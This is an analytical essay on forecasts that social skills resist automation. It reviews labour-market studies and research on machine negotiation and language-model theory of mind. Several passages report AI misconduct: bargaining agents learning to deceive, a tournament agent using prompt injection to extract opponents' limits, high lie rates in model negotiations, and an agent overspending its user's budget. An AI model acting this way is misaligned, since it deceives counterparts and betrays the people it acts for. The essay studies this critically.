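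The same problem affects the paper's finding that low-risk occupations averaged 48 on O\*NET's persuasion scale, while high-risk ones averaged 32. The classifier had learned from the researchers' labels which jobs to call low-risk, so this gap isn't separate evidence that persuasion protects jobs.

The forecast about social skills is only as good as the researchers' reasons for their labels, which are essentially those given on the page about emotion recognition and the Loebner Prize. The researchers competently used statistics to extend their opinion from 70 occupations to 702, but this added no evidence that the opinion was right about 2023 or 2033.

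### Rising pay for social skills

Labour-market data seemed to offer firmer support. In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), the economist David Deming reported that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce between 1980 and 2012, while jobs heavy in mathematics but less social shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew especially strongly in jobs that demanded both mathematical and social skills. Comparing two generations of young workers, Deming also found that social skills paid off much more in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s.

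He measured a job's social demands with O\*NET's entries for persuasion, negotiation and social perceptiveness, three of the four that Frey and Osborne used, plus one for coordination. His explanation was that people who work in teams can trade tasks, so that each does what he or she is relatively best at, and social skills make this trading easier. For example, a programmer who can explain what she needs to a designer saves everyone time.

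Deming's findings are good evidence that computers had not made social skills less valuable by 2012, but much weaker evidence about what machines would be able to do later. In the equation of Autor and colleagues, the value of nonroutine work rises as computers get cheaper, as long as no machine can do that work, so wages up to 2012 would have followed the same path whether a machine that could persuade people was five years away or impossible.

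The history of office work shows that strong demand for a skill can mislead forecasters about whether it will stay human. According to Autor and colleagues, earlier technology sharply increased the demand for people to do routine information processing, and the number of clerks rose rapidly in the nineteenth century. An economist of the time could have used good data to show that clerical skill was valuable, but computers later took over much of the work. High wages may even speed up automation, since, as Frey and Osborne pointed out, it becomes more profitable as labour gets more expensive relative to machines.

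### Kai-Fu Lee's popular version, and a dissent

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist, investor and former head of Google China, brought the claim to a much wider audience in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He expected that within ten to twenty years machines would be technically able to do 40 to 50 per cent of American jobs, and he advised people to look for safety in creative work and in work that depends on compassion. In some occupations, he expected machines to do the analysis and people to provide the human contact. A doctor might become more of a caregiver, who explains the machine's diagnosis and comforts the patient.

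Lee, who had survived lymphoma, wrote that the illness had changed his view of what matters in life. He concluded that the capacity to love sets people apart from machines. That in-principle claim may well be true, but it doesn't follow that caring jobs are safe. Lee would also have to assume either that a machine without love will comfort people badly, which is a skill claim, or that people will refuse its comfort however good it is, which is a preference claim. The reception of ELIZA in the 1960s should have raised doubts about the second assumption, at least for people who only want to talk.

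The historian Yuval Noah Harari disagreed in the same year, in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. He argued that what people call intuition about others is nothing more than pattern recognition by networks of neurons. He thought a machine that learned to recognise patterns in faces and voices might therefore become better than people at jobs that depend on judging what someone feels or intends.

Harari's dissent was only partial, because he expected the care of the sick, the young and the elderly to remain largely human for a long time. His reason, unlike Lee's, was that a nurse needs skilled hands as well as emotional skill, and he thought a reliable robot nurse was decades further off than an artificial family doctor. If he is right about intuition, a machine could in principle achieve social understanding. But his argument doesn't establish when that would happen, and a machine with the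 right kind of mechanism may still lack enough of the right data.

### McKinsey's two sets of dates

McKinsey's consultants did give dates, twice. In 2017 they broke about 800 occupations down into roughly 2,000 work activities and asked which capabilities each activity requires. Their list, as set out in Kane's slide presentation *A future that works* (2017), included three social capabilities: social and emotional sensing, social and emotional reasoning, and emotional and social output. Roughly, these mean recognising what someone feels, working out what to do about it, and responding suitably. A nurse who sees that a patient is frightened, decides that he needs an explanation, and gives it gently has used all three.

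Bjarne Corydon and colleagues wrote in a 2017 McKinsey report, quoted by Balslev, that social and emotional capabilities, together with creativity, were the "most resistant to machine-based competition".

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), published a few months after the release of ChatGPT, brought forward the dates at which experts expected machines to reach human level in a wide range of capabilities. According to a July 2023 Deseret News column by Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, McKinsey now expected machines to reach the top quarter of human performance in social and emotional sensing and reasoning 20 to 25 years earlier than it had predicted in 2017. By the mid-2030s, they would probably be better than three-quarters of workers at these skills and at social and emotional output. If the new date is about 2035, the old one for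 sensing and reasoning must have been between 2055 and 2060.

| McKinsey's estimate | Made in 2017 | Made in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest year for machines to match the median person at understanding natural language | 2027 | 2023 |
| Machines reach the top quarter of people in social and emotional sensing and reasoning | About 2055 to 2060, by subtraction | By the mid-2030s |
| Technical potential to automate managing and developing talent | 16% | 49% |
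| Technical potential to automate all working time | About 50% | 60 to 70% |
| Midpoint date for automating half of working time | About 2053 | 2045 |

The forecasts shifted by 20 to 25 years in only six years, a large correction even for technology forecasts. The psychology of comforting people had not changed in that time, but experts had seen a machine hold a conversation. This suggests that the dates forecast in 2017 reflected the machines of 2017 more than any knowledge of how difficult the task was. Turing had accused his critics of much the same habit in 1950.

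McKinsey also reported that the gap between the experts' early and late scenarios had narrowed, and took this as a sign of greater confidence. Some narrowing makes sense as an event comes closer, but one might expect people who have just moved an estimate by two decades to be less sure of the next one.

McKinsey's figure for managing and developing talent, which rose from 16 to 49 per cent, estimates what technology could do in principle if firms built it into working products. It is not a forecast that half of all managers would lose their jobs. McKinsey attributed the increase largely to machines' new ability to understand and use natural language. Much of a manager's work is talking and writing to people, so a machine that handles language better will score higher even if nobody has tested whether it can settle a quarrel between two employees.

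The forecast of actual adoption moved much less, with the midpoint for automating half of working time coming forward by only eight years. For that date, McKinsey's analysts also allowed for product development time, the cost of the technology compared with wages, and its slow spread around the world. They expected adoption to come later in countries such as India and Mexico, where wages are lower.

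## Negotiation, from the first learned bargainers in 2017 to 2026

Autor, Levy and Murnane's reasoning implied that a computer could not take over negotiation until somebody worked out the rules that good negotiators follow. In 2017, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained neural networks on 5,808 written negotiations between people, and reported in *Deal or No Deal?* that the networks learned to bargain in English without anyone giving them those rules.

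### Why bargaining is hard for a machine

In the Facebook task, two people divide a few books, hats and balls. Each item is worth a certain number of points to each person, and neither can see the other's values. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Suppose Ann and Ben have these values:

| Items | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 3 books | 2 points each | 1 point each |
| 3 hats | 1 point each | 2 points each |
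| 1 ball | 1 point | 1 point |

If they just share things out, Ann might take one book, two hats and the ball (5 points) and Ben two books and one hat (4 points). Both do better if Ann takes all the books (6 points) and Ben takes all the hats and the ball (7 points). The total rises from 9 to 13 because each gives up things the other values more.

Ann and Ben both benefit from discovering that they can trade books for hats. Their interests conflict over the ball, since whatever one gains the other loses.

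They are unlikely to find the trade unless one of them reveals what they value, which is risky. If Ann says she cares most about the books, Ben learns what to offer her and also how much he can ask for in return. He might demand the hats, the ball and one of the books, which would give him 8 points and her 4, and she would still do better to accept than to walk away with nothing.

When Ann tells Ben "you can have the hats if I get the books," she reveals something about what she values. She also makes an offer that she can't withdraw without annoying him. A program that writes fluent English may still bargain badly if it loses track of what it has given away or promised.

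### Bargainers that learned from transcripts

Lewis and colleagues first trained a network to imitate the people in the transcripts. It wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily. They tried two remedies. In one, the network bargained against a fixed copy of itself, and an algorithm adjusted the network's weights to favour messages that led to high scores. They kept the copy fixed because, when both networks changed, their messages drifted away from human language.

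The other remedy was planning ahead. Before each turn, the program composed ten possible messages. For each message, it simulated five ways the conversation might continue to the end and calculated its own points in each. It then sent the message with the highest average.

The researchers then had the programs bargain with online workers, who believed that they were dealing with other people.

| Program | Its average score | Human partner's average | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
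|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Imitation and planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Practice and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The program with both remedies outscored its human partners, so in a sense a machine was beating people at negotiation in 2017. But it earned fewer points than the milder program that only planned ahead, because so many of its negotiations ended without a deal. It often rephrased the same demand turn after turn, and people preferred zero points to giving in. The program had not learned to expect this because its practice partner gave in more easily. Pairs of people in the original transcripts averaged 6.0 points each, more than either the program or its human partners earned.

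The same program sometimes asked for items that were worth nothing to it. In one conversation, only the two hats were worth points to it, 5 each. It demanded everything except the ball, then conceded the four books. Its partner agreed, and the program scored the maximum of 10 while the partner scored 6.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had learned to deceive without any human design, and pointed out that deceit requires a guess at what the other party believes. The first claim fairly describes the behaviour, but it does not show that the agents guessed at their partners' beliefs, because nobody had built in any record of those beliefs. An agent could ask for books it did not want simply because simulated conversations that began that way tended to end well.

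### How CICERO planned and talked

Meta, formerly Facebook, built its next well-known negotiator to play the board game Diplomacy, a far harder setting than dividing hats with one partner for a few minutes. Seven players each command a European power and compete for territories called supply centres. They negotiate in private pairs, then all reveal their moves at once. An attack often needs another player's support, and players can break their promises.

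*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes CICERO, a Meta program that combined a language model with a separate planning system. The researchers could not rely on having the program play against itself, the method that had worked for chess and Go, because earlier Diplomacy programs trained that way had learned habits that human allies did not share. They therefore trained CICERO on records of about 125,000 online games, some 40,000 of which included the players' messages.

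CICERO began by predicting what everybody would do. One model estimated how people usually move, given the board and the conversation so far. A planning algorithm then adjusted that estimate for self-interest. In simplified form, it made the probability of a move proportional to

τ × e<sup>Q/λ</sup>

Here τ is the probability according to the human records, Q is how much the move would benefit the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows the records. As an invented example, suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet, and people who make such promises keep them 80% of the time. If λ is 0.1 and attacking would be worth 0.1 more to England than withdrawing, the predicted chance of an attack rises from 20% to about 40%. If the difference is 0.3, it rises to about 83%. CICERO could thus allow for broken promises without judging whether a particular message was a lie.

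It then chose its own best moves against the predicted ones. It also picked a move for the player it was talking to, choosing the one most helpful to itself among those the player seemed likely to make anyway. This pair of planned moves was called an intent.

The language model then wrote a message to fit the intent. If CICERO planned to enter Bulgaria with an ally's help, for example, the model might ask the ally for support there. The researchers had trained it on messages from old games, labelled with the moves that the writers seemed to have in mind. Because each message was based on what CICERO planned to do that turn, its messages were largely honest when it wrote them.

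Finally, several filters checked the draft. A set of 16 classifiers looked for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removed messages that did not match the plan. A third estimated how each message would change the other players' moves and blocked any that would hurt CICERO, such as one warning a neighbour of an attack. CICERO revised its plan every time it sent or received a message.

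Meta entered CICERO in 40 games of an online league in 2022 without telling its opponents. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents; in a seven-player game, equal players would each average 14.3%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. One player said afterwards that one of its accounts might be a bot, but nobody exposed it. The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which Bakhtin and colleagues thought had helped to hide its mistakes. They also said that CICERO considered only the current turn's moves when it talked, not how a message might affect a relationship later in the game.

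### Did it win by talking?

A player can score well in Diplomacy through good tactics, good negotiation or both. To separate the two, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 more games and measured what the negotiation achieved (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024).

CICERO won 20 of the 24 Diplomacy games, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. Still, whichever country it played, its average holdings were larger than those of human players.

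The researchers asked people to enter their intended moves before each round of negotiation and took CICERO's plans from its records. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient then made the suggested move without having planned it. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, compared with only 10.9% for CICERO's attempts to persuade people.

In a separate set of 180 games between copies of CICERO, the researchers varied how much the copies could say to each other. The most useful kind of communication gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres, too few to distinguish from chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. This is good evidence that CICERO did not need conversation to beat copies of itself, but weaker evidence about games with people, who respond to friendly messages in ways that a copy may not.

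The persuasion figures come from games with people, but those people knew that a machine was playing. Meta had hidden this from its players, whereas Wongkamjan and colleagues told theirs, most of whom could identify the machine by the end of a game. Players suspected 14.4% of CICERO's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people, although CICERO broke its commitments less often. Some players may have rejected good suggestions because they came from a bot. The gap between 21.1% and 10.9% therefore combines CICERO's lack of skill with the effect of players knowing that a bot was present, and the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

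The 2022 result shows that a machine could coordinate with people well enough to win a game that depends on negotiation, but not that it negotiated as well as they did.

### A tournament between instructions

Building CICERO took a large team and millions of messages from one game. Soon afterwards, anybody could make a negotiator by writing a prompt for a general-purpose language model. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a competition between such negotiators. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) first reported the results, with 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the version published in a scientific journal in 2026 covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

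Each entrant wrote instructions for an agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf. Every agent then bargained with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and the terms of a job offer. The tenancy and the job offer involved several issues, so the parties could gain by trading concessions, as Ann and Ben did. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and differed only in their instructions.

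The researchers had another model score the instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents got fewer points per deal than colder agents, but they failed to reach agreement so much less often that they earned more overall in negotiations with several issues. Dominant agents won more points in the deals they closed, but those deals created less combined value for the two sides. Lewis and colleagues had seen the same trade-off between good terms and reaching agreement in 2017, when their toughest bargainer got good terms but failed to reach a deal in two of every five negotiations.

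These are correlations, and people who write warm instructions may also write better ones in other ways. Warmth here is a style of writing, which an agent can have without feeling anything. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and agents tended to agree about which negotiations had been pleasant, so the style probably works on people too.

The entry that won the most value for itself used prompt injection, a technique that would not work on a person. It hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their limits. It then pressed them with a question popular among negotiation trainers, "How am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents' ratings of the experience were among the worst 4% in the competition. The overall winner relied on preparation. Before negotiating, it had to analyse its role, its priorities, its walk-away price and the other side's likely aims, and it kept that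 analysis from its opponent. It reached a deal 81% of the time and came near the top for value created, value won and the other side's satisfaction.

The competition shows which instructions work best for one model, but not whether any entry bargains better than a person, because the entries mostly faced each other.

### Newer models against people

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) made the best direct comparison so far in *PieArena*, setting OpenAI's GPT-5 against students finishing a negotiation course at a leading American business school. They measured each side's share of "the pie", the total gain from a deal over what both parties would get by walking away. If a seller has another offer of $500,000 and a buyer would pay at most $600,000, the pie is $100,000, and a price of $540,000 gives the buyer 60%.

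In the first exercise, 68 negotiations about the price of a property, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the value at stake and the students took 39.7%. The second exercise was a job offer with several terms to settle, and the students had just had extra coaching on that kind of problem. They took an average of 53.8% across 40 negotiations, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

In the property negotiation, the students were always the sellers and GPT-5 was always the buyer, so if the scenario favours buyers, some of GPT-5's lead of about 21 points comes from its role. The job exercise used randomly assigned roles and is the fairer test, though 40 negotiations are too few to rule out a modest advantage for either side. Together, the two results suggest that GPT-5 negotiates about as well as trained students.

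Zhu and colleagues also compared how much of the possible joint gain pairs of people and pairs of identical models found when negotiating another job offer.

| Pair | Share of the possible joint gain |
|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 96.0% |
| Two students | 87.4% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 | 80.5% |
| Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% |

When the researchers added software that made the models keep track of the other side's preferences and plan each round, none of them did significantly worse than the students. Some of the weaker models' trouble came from poor arithmetic rather than a poor understanding of the other party. GPT-4.1 calculated the value of its deals correctly only 5.4% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 99.6% of the time.

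Other recent tests found more obvious faults. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with several smaller OpenAI models in a sale where the seller could accept anything from $225,000 upwards. People settled at about $230,000, in the middle of the possible range. The paper reports that models playing sellers often disclosed their lowest price early, against their instructions, and that two of the models drifted to $225,000 whichever side they were on. That is an excellent price for a buyer, so the models were weak as sellers, and a buyer who knew this could exploit it.

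*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) likewise concluded that language models lack strategic depth in bargaining, but found that they improved considerably with feedback and further training. This fits PieArena's results, where the added planning software helped the weaker models most.

Bargainers with equal scores can also behave differently. In a study summarised in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), people and language models played bargaining games with several parties. Groups of each kind gained about the same in total, but the models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. In a market with both, the cautious bargainers might gain less.

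The stronger models also bluff. Zhu and colleagues used language models to check transcripts of negotiations between machines for lies, and validated the method against human judgements. They estimated lie rates of about 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. Models lied more when they haggled over price alone, where a claim about a rival offer or an urgent need is hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23% in negotiations with several issues to 50% in those over price alone. Models that lied more than their opponents took slightly larger shares, so training a model purely to win points could encourage lying.

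### Agents that buy and sell for people

An agent acting for someone else has to know what that person wants and respect their limits. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a simulated buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900. The purchase could look successful because the price was below the asking price, but it was $400 more than the buyer had hoped to spend. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of such transactions, lists broken budgets among the main dangers of letting agents trade.

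*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) bases its argument on the law, which requires a human agent to be loyal, stay within his authority and keep his client's secrets. Most tests of machine negotiators count deals and points, and a machine could do well on both while failing in all three duties.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. The models interviewed the employees about what they would like to buy and sell, then traded without asking for further approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

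Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals did not count. In two of the four versions, it randomly assigned each employee's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest public model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are large, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

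The people with the weaker agent did not notice the difference. They rated their deals as just as fair, and of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results that Haiku got them. Some of those 11 may have had good reasons, such as caring more about getting the right chair than about saving three dollars. Customer satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of how well an agent bargains.

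Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference to prices in Anthropic's market, whereas agents told to be dominant won more points in the MIT competition. These results are compatible because an experiment with 69 people can easily miss an effect that shows up across 120,000 negotiations. Colleagues selling each other ping-pong balls may also give an aggressive agent little chance to get a better price.

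Nobody in the Anthropic experiment haggled in person, so we can't tell from it whether employees would have got better prices themselves. The 46% is some evidence against the claim that people will refuse to let a machine negotiate for them, but it comes from employees of an AI company who volunteered for the trial, about the most favourable group one could ask.

### The negotiators nobody has tested

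The human opponents in these negotiation studies were online workers, Diplomacy players and business students. None of the studies tested machines against purchasing managers, trade-union officials, lawyers or diplomats, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues tested machine persuasion against professional canvassers and champion debaters. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students performed about as well as professional negotiators. This makes their comparison more informative, but the argument is indirect, and a professional who has dealt with the same supplier for ten years has knowledge that no classroom exercise can include. Some of the newest work has no human opponents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), for example, compares agents in supply-chain bargaining with a theoretical negotiator who would reach any profitable deal within two rounds.

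Companies have begun using automated negotiators without such tests. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Walmart began using an automated system in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff had no time to handle one by one. The alternative was often no negotiation, so the system could be worth using even if a good human buyer would have done better.

O\*NET's definition of negotiation is about reconciling differences, so it fits a mediator better than a buyer. All the machines in this section bargained for one side. Mediation is a different task, because the mediator has no stake in the outcome and must be trusted by both of the hostile parties. Frey and Osborne rated mediators' jobs as unlikely to be automated. Their forecast about negotiation is holding, but mostly because machines have not been tested against mediators.

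## Reading other minds and passing for human, 2018 to 2026

A mediator has to notice when one side in a quarrel has a false belief about the other. Researchers usually test children for this ability with a false-belief test, in which they tell the child a story and ask what a character with a mistaken belief will do. For several years, researchers have also given these stories to language models and argued about what the scores mean.

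### A mislabelled bag

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) used a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label without looking inside. She then phones a friend to say what she has found. The question is what she tells him the bag is full of.

Sam tells him the bag is full of chocolate. To work this out, a reader has to separate what is in the bag from what Sam believes is in it, which she can judge only from the label. But a machine could also get the answer from a cruder rule, that characters in these stories always name whatever is on the label. Psychologists have published such stories since the 1980s, and a model trained on their papers could have learned the rule without tracking what Sam believes.

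If the bag is made of transparent plastic and the rest of the story stays the same, Sam can see the popcorn and should say "popcorn". A reader who tracks what Sam knows will change the answer, while the crude rule still gives "chocolate". Researchers can therefore use the altered story to distinguish inference from a memorised pattern, but only while it is new, because later models may train on it once it is published.

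### From GPT-3's failures to Kosinski's report

Researchers first produced these stories in bulk with simple programs. A machine could do well on some early sets, including one from 2018, by learning how the program assembled the stories. ToMi, a 2019 set, therefore included random distracting events.

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, on ToMi. Each question offered two possible locations for an object, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-3 scored 90 to 100% on questions about where the object really was or had been, but at most 60% on questions about what the characters believed, which depended on who had seen the object move.

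GPT-3 also did badly on questions about everyday situations, scoring 55% on a set with three possible answers each, more than 30 percentage points below people. In one question, Aubrey spends the summer babysitting Tracy's children to earn extra money, and the model has to choose what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 chose saving up for a vacation, which would make sense for Aubrey, but the right answer was showing Aubrey some appreciation.

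Larger versions of GPT-3 did only slightly better than smaller ones, and Sap and colleagues concluded that making models bigger was probably not the most effective way to give them social abilities. That claim is still hard to judge, because developers changed the training of later models as well as their size. But the low scores did not last long. In February 2023, Kosinski reported in the first version of his paper that the newest version of GPT-3.5 solved false-belief stories about as well as nine-year-old children.

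### Changing one detail

Ullman (2023), a psychologist at Harvard, replied the same month in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He took Kosinski's stories, changed a detail in each, and recorded how likely GPT-3.5 was to complete a sentence about Sam's belief with "chocolate".

| Change to the story | What Sam should believe | Probability that GPT-3.5 answered "chocolate" |
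|---|---|---|
| None | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing that depends on the label | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her that it holds popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

GPT-3.5 also failed on a story about a cat. John puts the cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark then moves it to a box and goes to work. The model gave a 99% probability that when they both come home, Mark will think the cat is in the basket, although he moved it himself.

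The errors were not entirely consistent. When Ullman asked what Sam "loves eating" in the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 leaned towards popcorn, at 58%. He had reported the opposite in an earlier draft, and he traced the difference to an extra space before one sentence.

Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right, such as 5 × 5, and then fails completely on 213 × 261. It is more likely to have memorised the easy ones than to have 99% of the ability to multiply. The argument is convincing for GPT-3.5, but it couldn't settle anything about later models, and Ullman expected that some of them might pass.

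Kosinski made his test much harder. Each of his 40 tasks now had eight versions. The first four were the original story and three variations, in which Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains. The other four repeated these with popcorn and chocolate swapped. For each version, a model had to answer one question about the bag and one about Sam, and it failed the whole task if any of its 16 answers was wrong. A model choosing between the two words at random would solve about one task in 65,000.

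GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies. In the popcorn story with the cousin, which closely resembles a variation that GPT-3.5 had failed, GPT-4 gave the right answer 99.6% of the time. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September 2021, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on them. Scores fell once Kosinski added the controls, which suggests that Ullman was right about the first version, but GPT-4 still solved most of the stricter one.

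Models continued to struggle with stories about transparent containers. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the wording of these stories a little at a time to find out why. They concluded that models often failed to make the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Even if this failure reflects ignorance about materials, it is still a weakness in reading minds, because much of that skill consists of knowing what people can see from where they stand.

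### How people do on the same tests

The comparisons with children relied on scores from older studies. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same written questions. The study had 1,907 human participants in total. It used five kinds of test, with new items written for the tests that were already published so that a model could not succeed from memory alone.

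| Test | GPT-4 compared with people | LLaMA2-70B compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Both near perfect | Both near perfect |
| Irony | Better | Worse |
| Hints, where a speaker asks for something indirectly | Better | Worse |
| Strange stories, about things like misdirection | Better | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Better |

The faux pas results look peculiar because LLaMA2-70B, from Meta, was otherwise the weakest of the three main models. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and she presumably didn't. GPT-4 identified that Jill would be hurt but usually answered that the story did not make clear whether Lisa knew.

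Strachan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was answering too cautiously, so they asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 then answered correctly every time. LLaMA2's excellent score was weaker evidence of ability than it first appeared, because the correct answer to the key question is always no. A model that tends to answer that people didn't know will therefore get full marks, and further tests suggested that LLaMA2 had this tendency. The researchers learned only by varying the questions that a score on one kind of test can understate or overstate a model's ability.

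They also tested 757 people on stories with changes like Ullman's. GPT models did poorly, as before, but people failed half of the altered versions too. This weakens Ullman's argument, which assumes that such changes make no difference to anyone who has theory of mind. Perhaps the participants were skimming, or expected a familiar puzzle and answered that one. Whatever the reason, failing an altered story cannot by itself show that a machine lacks an ability people have.

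### Knowing what Mary knows, and using it

All the same, a model that answers questions about beliefs correctly may make no use of those beliefs when it has something else to do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories to test this. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

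- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

The first question asks what someone believes. The other two require the model to work out that belief unprompted and then apply it. Guessing would score 50% on each.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
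| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Scores far below 50% can't come from guessing. The models seem to have based their answers on the facts about the can, although they had just correctly identified what Mary knew. GPT-4o made the same mistake about a woman carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. When told to reason step by step about what her neighbour would do, it listed the dangers of snakes and predicted that he would alert animal control, without taking into account that he didn't know the snake was there.

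Gu and colleagues then added each model's own answer to the first question to the prompt as a reminder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's predictions of behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9% correct, and its judgements from 24.9% to 84.1%. It could evidently use the information when reminded of it. GPT-4o gained less, and still only 42.2% of its judgements were correct.

Someone could read the judgement question, "was that reasonable?", as asking whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea, and answer no regardless of what Mary believed. People answered the three kinds of question more consistently than the models did, so the wording can't have been too confusing. But the question about what Mary will do is the better evidence because it doesn't have this ambiguity.

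Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) drew a similar distinction in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*. They called predicting what others will do "literal" theory of mind, and acting suitably on those predictions "functional" theory of mind. If an opponent at rock, paper, scissors always plays rock, a model needs the literal kind to predict rock and the functional kind to play paper. Riemer and colleagues had language models play simple games like this with very simple partners. Some models predicted well but played badly, and the reverse also happened. They argued that almost all existing tests measure only the literal kind, while most people who want to know whether a machine understands others care about the functional kind.

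That seems right for the social skills in Frey and Osborne's forecast. A negotiator has to make offers that take the other side's beliefs into account, so describing those beliefs accurately is not enough. People also fail to act on what they know about each other, so it would be fair to compare how often machines fail with how often people do. Few of these tests have measured the human rate.

### Whether the failures persist

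*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) compares models with people on a task in which the models had to plan actions that would lead someone else to hold a particular belief. The published differences between the groups imply the following success rates on the false-belief tasks.

| Group | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% |
| People | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% |
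| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% |

GPT-5 was clearly better than people at planting beliefs, although it did little better than chance at predicting whether Mary would pay for her mouldy chips. One possible explanation is that a task about planting a belief draws attention to that belief, much as the reminder did in *SimpleToM*. If so, the remaining weakness is noticing that somebody's beliefs matter when nobody has mentioned them.

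Models that write out their reasoning before answering also do better on altered stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), a version of Claude that did so had perfect results in ten of 14 scores on modified tasks, compared with four without the reasoning. The other four scores were zero with or without reasoning. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a story was a classic false-belief test. This does not prove that they had memorised the answers, but it does mean that such stories are no longer very new to them.

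Setting out every character's beliefs in full is harder for models than answering a single question. On *OmniToM* (2026), which tests this, GPT-5 scored between about 86 and 90 out of 100 on false-belief stories, depending on which aspect of the beliefs the researchers scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review from October, still describes models' predictions about others as an unreliable guide to how the models themselves act. It also reports a role-playing test in which strong models did worse than people, especially on false beliefs.

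On the standard stories, language models now largely avoid the failures that Sap and colleagues found in 2022, and they also avoid many of the kind that Ullman found. GPT-5 still had trouble applying someone's belief to predict their behaviour, scoring 64.4%. It is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, so that score may not be the current limit.

### Inference or imitation

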